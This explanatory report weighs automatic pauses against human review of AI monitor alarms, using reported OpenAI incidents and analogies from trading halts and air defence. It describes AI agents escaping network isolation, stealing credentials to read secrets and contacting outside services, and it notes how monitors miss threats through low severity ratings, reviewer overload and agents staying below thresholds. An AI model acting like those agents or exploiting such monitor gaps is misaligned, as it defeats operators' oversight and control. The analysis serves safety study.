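| Reviewers never err | 19.6 minutes | 13.6 days |
| They pause for half of the false alarms | 9.8 minutes | 6.8 days |
| They dismiss one real alarm in ten, and the threat runs for another day | Automation is cheaper even if the review takes no time | 13.5 days |
| They never err, but real alarms are 100 times rarer relative to false ones | 32.7 hours | 3.7 years |

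Mistaken dismissals of real alarms matter most when pauses are cheap. If a pause costs $20,000 and each mistaken dismissal allows another day of harm, reviewers who dismiss more than about 1.4% of real alarms are worse than no reviewers. If a pause costs $20 million, dismissing one in ten real alarms hardly affects whether review is worthwhile.

Because the rule requires responders to pause when in doubt, they are likely to dismiss fewer real threats but pause for more false alarms. If they cleared only three quarters of the false alarms in time, the rule would cost about $4.9 million per alarm for the expensive run, compared with $19.6 million for an automatic pause. For the cheap test, it would cost about $35,000 per alarm, compared with $19,600 for an automatic pause.

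Harm may also come all at once, as when an agent publishes a stolen file or deletes a database. The length of the review then matters only because it affects the chance, q, that the harm happens during the review. If the total harm is H, the expected cost of the review is p·q·H. With p still at 2%, if the threat would do $5 billion of harm and a needless pause would cost $20 million, the automatic pause is cheaper once q exceeds about 20%. So a company could reasonably refuse even a five-minute review if it thought the damage was likely to happen in those five minutes, and allow a long one if the damage was days away. If the harm is already complete when the alarm sounds, neither an automatic pause nor a review prevents it.

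The 3.7 years in the table is a reason to doubt the assumption of steady harm. Nobody would knowingly let a possible threat run for years just because most alarms are false. In that time, a real threat would probably grow or become impossible to undo, and the formula has no term for either.

### Too many alarms and routine approval

The 2% figure for real alarms is plausible, because even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. If a company runs 10,000 agents in a day and two of them do something dangerous, a monitor that catches both and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 102 alarms. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 51 hours, more than two people could work in a day even without breaks. OpenAI's July tests involved more than 10,000 agents.

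The default to pause protects against overload in principle, because an alarm that nobody has time to examine leads to a pause. But responders may apply the rule less strictly over time, even while it formally remains in force. Someone who has cleared fifty false alarms in a week, and knows that a pause will delay a colleague's experiment, will probably need less and less evidence to judge an alarm "conclusively" false.

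OpenAI's automated investigators should reduce the load on human reviewers by discarding weak alarms. But they can also discard real ones, and there is some evidence that this happened. According to Mediafax, when OpenAI looked for cases like that of 20 September, it found other agents that had reached outside services, and its monitoring had not given all of them the severity rating the company expected. If an alert is rated too low, it may never trigger a page, and the 30-minute period would then not start.

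Some of the errors were misinterpretations of alerts. In certain cases, the agent's requests reached services outside the isolated environment but didn't get the information it was looking for, and this was taken as a sign that it had failed to get out. It isn't clear whether staff or software drew this conclusion. Either could easily do so after many harmless alerts, because an escape that achieves nothing looks much like a failed attempt.

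OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have caught the July attack in good time is more favourable. But OpenAI says that for this retrospective analysis it had improved the monitor's ability to catch these behaviours "using the hindsight of our investigation". Neither of its August posts gives the rate of false alarms, the number of pages sent to responders in a week or the share of alarms that responders cleared. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the responders are overloaded.

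The chance that an alarm is real also varies between models and settings. In a simulated version of the July test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into forbidden security infrastructure in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. In another comparison, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A threshold that suits an experimental model with few safeguards could therefore be much too sensitive for a released one.

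Human responders may become less reliable as models become better behaved. OpenAI hopes that future models will behave as their developers intend so reliably that its monitors never stop them. Responders would then see almost nothing but false alarms and have little practice with real ones. Planting realistic test alarms among the others would give them practice and also measure how many real alarms people dismiss, which is m in the calculation.

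If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Users want their tasks finished and have probably seen several false alarms, so many will approve the next action after a glance. When software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops without offering a review. This avoids routine approval, but it also means nobody can correct a false alarm during the task.

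### Defence at machine speed

The main argument for removing the review is that agents can do a great deal in half an hour. OpenAI concluded from the summer's events that it needs safeguards which "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". It also expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. If a model finds a weakness and exploits it within seconds, the attack has already happened by the time a person reads the alert.

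In the July incident, a human review of the permitted 30 minutes would have been fast enough. According to the timeline in the technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and by 14:43 the agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys. If responders had been paged at once and had paused everything 30 minutes later, the pause would have come about two hours before 14:43. Faster models will shorten that margin, and if a company waits for proof that 30 minutes is too long, the proof will come from an incident.

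Automatic pauses can be abused, because anyone who can set off the alarm can stop the run. A rival, a disgruntled employee or an agent with aims of its own might do so deliberately. In the expensive case above, each pause triggered this way would cost the company $20 million, and would probably cost whoever triggered it much less. Deliberate false alarms also lower p and make responders distrust the monitor. An attacker may want this before a real attack.

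Human review makes it harder for an attacker to trigger a pause with a false alarm, because the attacker has to mislead a person as well as a program. But since the default is to pause, the attacker only has to create enough doubt that the responders can't rule out a threat within 30 minutes.

How much this matters depends on what is paused. A needless pause in training wastes time and money, but the company can resume later. If a false alarm pauses a model that is defending a network, it could remove the defence just as an attack begins. An automatic pause therefore looks safest for experiments that nobody outside the company depends on. For a defending model, a company would want a narrower countermeasure, such as cutting off one agent or one set of credentials, and perhaps a second signal from an independent monitor before doing anything broader.

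### The incident of 20 September 2026

A real case arose about a month after OpenAI announced the rule. An agent in a training run was trying to identify the writer of a blog post without access to the live internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of what followed.

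Mediafax reported that the monitoring system detected the breach about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and that a human reviewer began examining it three minutes later. It was a Sunday, and the three summer alerts had also come at weekends, but this time the review began almost immediately.

The run was expected to halt automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was one of the most severe, which seems likely for an agent that had broken out of its isolation, the pause came about two hours later than the rule allowed.

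The August rule required the responders to pause unless they could show that the alarm was false. The alarm was real, so they should have paused even though the automatic stop had failed. They may have taken the software's inaction as a sign that the case did not call for a stop, or each may have thought that the decision belonged to someone else. In either case, adding an automatic stop had made the human duty less clear. Before it was added, the person on call knew that nothing would happen unless she acted.

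TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that the "kill switch failed". That is fair if "kill switch" means the automatic trigger, but staff could still stop the run by hand, and they did. They had difficulty deciding to stop it. A more reliable trigger would not have helped them decide, but written rules on who could decide to stop the run might have.

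The delay apparently did little damage, because the agent had only asked a chatbot questions. But it lasted nearly as long as the agents of 19 July took to reach the 956 secrets after the first alert. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for responding to alerts.

### The eleven-day pause

OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) called the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack insufficient.

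The pause was broad because an assumption in OpenAI's safety case had failed. The safety case, the structured argument that the work was safe enough to carry out, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was now known to be wrong, and the low severity ratings in similar cases cast doubt on the second. Other runs relied on the same argument, so stopping only the run that had raised the alarm would have made little sense.

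This decision differed from the one facing an engineer with a 30-minute limit because OpenAI's leaders had days to consider it and could set conditions for lifting the pause. The company also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run, although the original training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. Starting again removes the doubt about what the old model had learned but discards the work already done.

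During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of its research environments. It had kept a few network connections to services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

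OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement as an offline world. For now, the company trains its most advanced models without internet access. This lowers h in the calculation, because an agent that cannot reach outsiders does less harm per minute while somebody reviews an alarm. It may improve safety more than shortening the review would, as long as the isolation holds, which was also the assumption in September.

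Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI counts the pause as 11 days, starting from the day of the incident, although it decided on the wider stop only afterwards. It announced the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The conditions for restarting had been public since September, but people outside OpenAI could not ask whether it had met them until the models had been training for 22 days.

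## Knight Capital, 2012, and automatic trading halts

Stock markets ran on fast software long before AI companies had agents to pause, and they have used both improvised and automatic stops. In August 2012, staff at Knight Capital tried to repair a runaway trading program by hand while it was losing about $10 million a minute. Stock exchanges, by contrast, set the rules for emergency halts years in advance, and the halts take effect without anyone's approval.

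Knight was a broker in New Jersey that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, investigated the failure and settled with the firm, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The fullest account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

### The server that nobody checked

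Knight's router was software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code to take part. The code was meant to replace an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that had switched on the old feature and would now switch on the new one.

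By then Power Peg was defective. It had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders even after filling the customer's order.

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. A two-person rule, which requires two authorised people for an action, would probably have caught the omission within minutes. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event.

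Knight had one more chance to catch the problem before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, when the market opened, it had sent 97 of them to a group of staff, and nobody had acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. Even someone who did might have ignored them, since a message that a long-abandoned feature is disabled could be taken to mean that the system was working as intended.

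When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

### The fix that spread the fault

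Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, lagged in heavy trading and couldn't block orders. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new one had come from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left it mainly to its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market.

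In one of its attempts, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This looked sensible. Knight had just changed the router, the router was now misbehaving, and undoing the latest change is among the most common repairs in software. But whether a server behaved depended on the orders it received as well as the code it ran:

| Code on the server | Orders without the flag | Orders with the flag |
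|---|---|---|
| New code | Normal trading | Normal trading |
| Old code | Normal trading | Power Peg sends orders without stopping |

Until late July, all eight servers ran the old code safely because no orders carried the flag that activated Power Peg. On 1 August, the exchange's new programme started and flagged orders began to arrive. They did no harm on the seven servers with the new code, but they activated Power Peg on the eighth, which still had the old code. The team then removed the new code from the other seven, which restored the old code. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those seven servers began to run Power Peg too.

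A second reader could have caught this without having heard of Power Peg. If the new code was to blame, the seven servers that had it should have been malfunctioning. Comparing the orders each server was sending would have shown that the trouble came from the only server without the new code. A search for the morning's error messages would have turned up the 97 emails, which the SEC says nobody used to diagnose the problem even after the market opened. The reader could also have suggested removing the code from one server first to see what happened, which would have limited the damage from the removal to that server.

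The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a five-minute check with the router still running would have cost about $50 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares. As in the calculation for OpenAI's alarms, stopping first and reviewing during the stop would have been much cheaper. Disconnecting the router would have delayed customers' orders and embarrassed the firm, but Knight could have done it without knowing the cause.

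The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, someone would have had to take a large broker's router off the market on their own authority, minutes after the opening and perhaps over a trivial fault. It is unclear whether anyone proposed disconnecting it. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of the failed repair or the share of the loss that came after it, and it mentions no one outside the technology team who examined the repair plan.

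The incident also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (Associated Press, 2013) reports that Knight's own shares lost three quarters of their value in two days. Getco, a rival, helped to bail the firm out and later merged with it.

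### The limit that Knight never connected

Knight already had most of what it needed for an automatic stop. The account in which the position built up on 1 August had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average rate, the position would have passed $2 million in under a second. A limit that low might also have stopped trading on harmless days. But even a $100 million limit would have been reached in about 40 seconds, and if losses grew in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

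One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies. The firm also reviewed its controls in 2011, as a new SEC rule required, but the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The firm had a year to design a stop for the router but assigned nobody to think about it.

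### US market-wide circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a preset stop that triggers automatically at a threshold and that people can reset. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. The presidential commission that studied the crash noted that markets had halted anyway as their systems failed, and preferred a planned halt to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

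Under the present rules, software tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and compares it each second with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. People watch and talk to each other throughout, but nobody has to approve the halt.

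The exchanges settled on these thresholds after earlier ones worked badly. In October 1997 the original breakers tripped for the first time, at falls of about 4.5% and 7%, and the second halt closed the market for the day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) says many people thought afterwards that the thresholds had been too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without tripping a breaker, and in 2012 the exchanges lowered the thresholds to their present levels.

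The new breakers first tripped in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. All four halts were at the 7% threshold.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. All of the more than 9,000 shares stopped trading in time, and every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end. One weak point was that the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped its own trading by hand. It did so about a minute late, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

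It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group thought they had, but its members came from the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was largely judging rules its members had written. The SEC made the rules permanent in a 2022 order (Federal Register, 2022) but called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Prices usually swing most just after the market opens and then settle, so prices that settled after a halt at 9:35 would probably have done so anyway. The SEC accepted that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

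Other studies are somewhat favourable. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that selling pressure eased after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts supported buying of the worst-hit stocks. It concluded that halts help stabilise the market.

### China's four days

China's regulator announced its own circuit breaker in December 2015. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day. The exchanges had consulted the public first, and 文汇报 (2015), a Shanghai newspaper, reports that they cut the 5% halt from 30 minutes to 15 because investors found 30 too long. Some market participants had called the breaker largely unnecessary, because China already limited how far each share could move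 in a day.

It tripped on its first trading day, 4 January 2016. A UBS analyst noted in a report on the news site 鉅亨網 (2016) that the index had been down about 4% for most of the morning. The fall reached 5% soon after lunch. When trading resumed, the fall grew from 5% to 7% in six minutes as trading surged, and the market closed early.

The next morning the regulator's spokesman defended the breaker, saying that the halt had given investors some time to cool off and that the market needed to adjust to a new rule. 科技日报's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016) printed the statement in full. Two days later the index's loss reached 5% at 9:42, according to a notice from the Hong Kong exchange, HKEX's *關於實施指數熔斷的公告* (2016). Trading resumed at 9:57, and the German broadcaster DW reports that the loss reached 7% one minute later. The market had traded for a total of 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended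 the breaker that night. It was the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016).

The regulator said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its negative effect outweighed its positive one (Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). This is plausible, since investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic data and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But these reasons don't explain why the market fell the last two percentage points so quickly on both days.

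### Why traders rush towards a threshold

The usual explanation is the magnet effect. Suppose an investor must raise cash today to repay a loan, and the index is down 4.5%. If the fall reaches 5%, she can't sell for 15 minutes, and if it then reaches 7%, she can't sell until tomorrow. She would rather wait for a better price, but it's safer to sell now. Other investors in the same position also sell, which pushes the index closer to a halt. The journalist 唐 (2016) wrote that on both days in China, investors sold together because they feared being unable to sell later.

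*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. In the model, prices swing more violently as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and the paper's data supported this prediction. The paper also found that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, so this "magnet effect" is a drawback of breakers but doesn't prove that markets shouldn't have them.

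The US evidence on whether halt thresholds attract prices is weaker than either side suggests. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as the decline neared 7%, while the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the halts. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so there was little trading before them to study. The Working Group argued that the thresholds did not attract prices, because the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%. That is some evidence that 13% did not attract prices, but little evidence about the minutes before the index first reached 7%. Better support for the group's view comes from 11 March, when the index fell by just over 6% and then turned back.

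The design of China's breaker probably made the magnet effect worse. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. In the United States, the index would have to fall another six points to trigger a second halt, which would last only 15 minutes. The magnet effect may therefore come mostly from the fear of a long closure. This is untested in the United States, where no index has yet come close enough to the 20% fall that would close the market for the day.

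A threshold can also attract people who want to exploit it. China caps how far a single share's price can rise in a day, and VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes speculators who push a share up to its limit and sell it at a profit the next day.

Knight's router could not have rushed to trade before reaching a limit, because it had no information about limits and no way to act on it. Whether a threshold hastens the danger therefore depends on whether the people or systems it constrains can anticipate it. A capable AI agent might learn where a proposed circuit breaker's threshold lies and act before reaching it, or stay just below it.

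### Arguing before the emergency

China's circuit breaker weakens the case for advance review. Its designers published a draft, invited objections and changed the rule in response, but it still failed at its first test. The consultation shortened the first halt but left the two thresholds unchanged. US breakers had tripped at similar levels in 1997, also closing the market early, and US exchanges had then abandoned those levels. Anyone who knew that history could have objected to the thresholds before January.

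Still, people outside the regulator could read the rule and say within days what was wrong with it, and the regulator could withdraw it in an evening. Withdrawing it was also safer than Knight's reversal, because it restored the rules investors had traded under until the week before.

US exchanges have built more review into their automatic trading halts. They run industry-wide tests in which firms practise receiving a halt message and resuming trading. After any real halt, the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months. They must also review the rules whenever the market falls by more than 5%, even if the fall doesn't trigger a halt.

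An emergency fix usually gets none of this. Whoever is present writes it from the evidence available, and the people who know the old code or would bear the consequences may never see it. Knight could not have written its repair in advance, because nobody foresaw a missed server. But it could have written and rehearsed an instruction to disconnect the router whenever it sent out far more orders than had come in, and let either a person or a program carry it out. The technicians would still have had to find the eighth server, but they could have searched for it without the router sending more orders.

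## Air and missile defence: Vincennes, Patriot and Petrov

Air-defence crews, like stock exchanges, work from rules written well before an emergency. But a crew also has to judge, sometimes within a minute, whether the object on its radar is a threat the rules describe, and nobody can reverse a mistake once the missile hits. Armed forces have used highly automated systems for this work since the 1980s, so there is some evidence of what a human check adds when time is short.

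| Event | Time to decide | What the equipment indicated | Who or what decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Seven minutes in all, under one for the captain | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code (correct) | The captain, relying on spoken reports | 290 people died |
| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | An incoming missile (wrong) | The crew, relying on the system's classification | Two people died |
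| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | An incoming missile (wrong) | The system, after an officer's order | One person died |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Several minutes | Five missiles from the United States (wrong) | The duty officer | No retaliation |

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes was an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf. It carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that can track many aircraft at once. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

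The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes. The airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian identification code. Aegis tracked it correctly, but the crew told Rogers that an Iranian fighter was descending towards the ship.

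The crew first misidentified the aircraft. Military ships query approaching aircraft by radio, and a device on the aircraft replies with a code. Early in the flight, the ship's equipment briefly picked up a code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment set to the airfield's distance while the airliner flew on. He reported that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room disputed the identification.

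Twenty to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists thought that he was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected data that didn't fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his own screen, which would also have shown the aircraft climbing. He told the investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with. Three other members of the crew also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

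Checking the altitude would have taken seconds. The aircraft was approaching at five to six miles a minute, so a ten-second check would have let it come about a mile closer, which mattered when it was already within ten miles. But Rogers had earlier been willing to wait for better evidence. He let the aircraft come closer than 20 miles, against his adviser's recommendation, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it, but the evidence he then received was wrong.

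About three minutes before Rogers fired, his crew told the admiral in charge of the task force that an F-14 was approaching, and asked him to agree to an attack if it didn't turn away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. The admiral could have refused, but he had been given the wrong identification and apparently had no separate information to check it against, so the plan was in effect unreviewed. His staff had airline schedules in an office on the flagship but hadn't plotted them in the room where he was working. A schedule sent to the ships five days earlier listed a Sunday flight from Bandar Abbas, and Flight 655 took off 27 minutes after its listed time.

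Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and wasn't answering warnings. Crowe may be right, and his argument is also a reason to doubt that software alone would have done better. Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, and a system that automatically fired at anything that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have shot down Flight 655.

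Even so, Crowe wanted officers to confirm reports of this kind before the captain fired. He also wanted better displays, because the large screens Rogers relied on couldn't show altitude as it changed. Crowe had himself repeated the crew's error when he first told the public that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

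### Patriot in Iraq, March and April 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistaken identity is more likely.

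On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's identification device also didn't answer the battery's query, probably because of a power failure that gave the crew no warning.

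The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change. But waiting would have been dangerous if it had been a real missile.

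The British summary doesn't name the mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they authorised the shot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure in the war as largely automatic. If the crew authorised the shot, they were in the loop, but their approval added little to the computer's classification.

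After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They let batteries stay in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and one did. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

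A news report in the AI Incident Database, based on a summary by US Central Command, gives a different account of the false track, in which a battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the coordination centre, which made the same mistake. In both accounts, the extra step failed. As with Knight's repair, the effect of the order depended on a setting that the person giving it did not know or had forgotten.

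According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. The two wrong engagements in that time amount to about one for every 20,500 sorties, but they were also two of the system's eleven engagements, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. Eleven is a small sample, but the share was high because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The same effect makes most of an AI monitor's alarms false when real threats are rare. A crew deciding whether to trust Patriot needed to know how often it was right when it identified something as a missile, and its record of being nearly always right about aircraft didn't show that.

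The board recommended more operator control, but it also called the missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Hawley thinks shooting down ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for a person to direct each step. After the second accident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, required its own specific authorisation for every shot. Getting this authorisation often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the effect of such a delay was never tested.

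### Automation bias

The crews' reliance on Patriot is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid despite better evidence, or to miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flight task that included watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Some also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

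When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted them. A reviewer who behaved like these students would block only about a third of an automated system's mistaken actions.

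In the earlier calculation for AI alarms, the longest worthwhile review of a $20,000 pause would fall from 19.6 minutes to about seven if reviewers accepted 65% of false alarms.

The laboratory students had less training than soldiers and much less at stake, so the percentages may not apply to soldiers. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had fewer independent sources of information to check, and even a sceptical crew could have done little in that minute except wait. Automation bias explains more when contrary evidence is available. It was available on the Vincennes, but the officer there trusted his colleagues when he would have done better to trust the computer.

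Hawley doubts that training can fully solve the problem. People are poor at watching a system that almost never requires them to step in, and they lose the skill to take over because they rarely use it. An Army general described the job to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley had warned the Army of these problems in 1992. He thinks its crews should practise on difficult cases and learn from experience when to trust the system, since in his view an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

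### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

A Soviet officer made the opposite choice from the Patriot crews when his equipment reported an attack. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) recounts that the Soviet Union was on alert and feared retaliation for shooting down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, which had killed 269 people. Just after midnight, its satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes, it reported four more launches.

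Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm. He later told The Washington Post that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new system. In a 2013 BBC interview, he added that operators looking for visible signs of a launch had seen none, though the rules required him to rely on the computer. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the warning.

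Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like, which the software lacked. A programmer could have written a rule to doubt small attacks, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. Petrov also had more time than a Patriot crew. Soviet ground radars would have detected real missiles some minutes later, so his report didn't have to be final.

But this was one person's judgement, and by his own account Petrov thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. He told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack. He also believed that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported one. If he was right about them, the outcome depended partly on who was on duty. His superiors could not check his reasoning in the first few minutes any better than they could have checked a report of an attack. If the missiles had been real,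 he would have left them even less time to respond.

It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. The case supports having a person who can doubt the machine, but adding a second person with separate information would have been safer.

### Who gets the blame

Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the people operating an automated system often take the blame for its failures, even when they had little control. She compares the nearest human to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, because that person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Many people blamed the pilots, who had suddenly taken over from an autopilot that normally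 did most of the flying.

The Tornado case doesn't fit this well. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The British board also found many causes, including the software's criteria and the missing radio equipment. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

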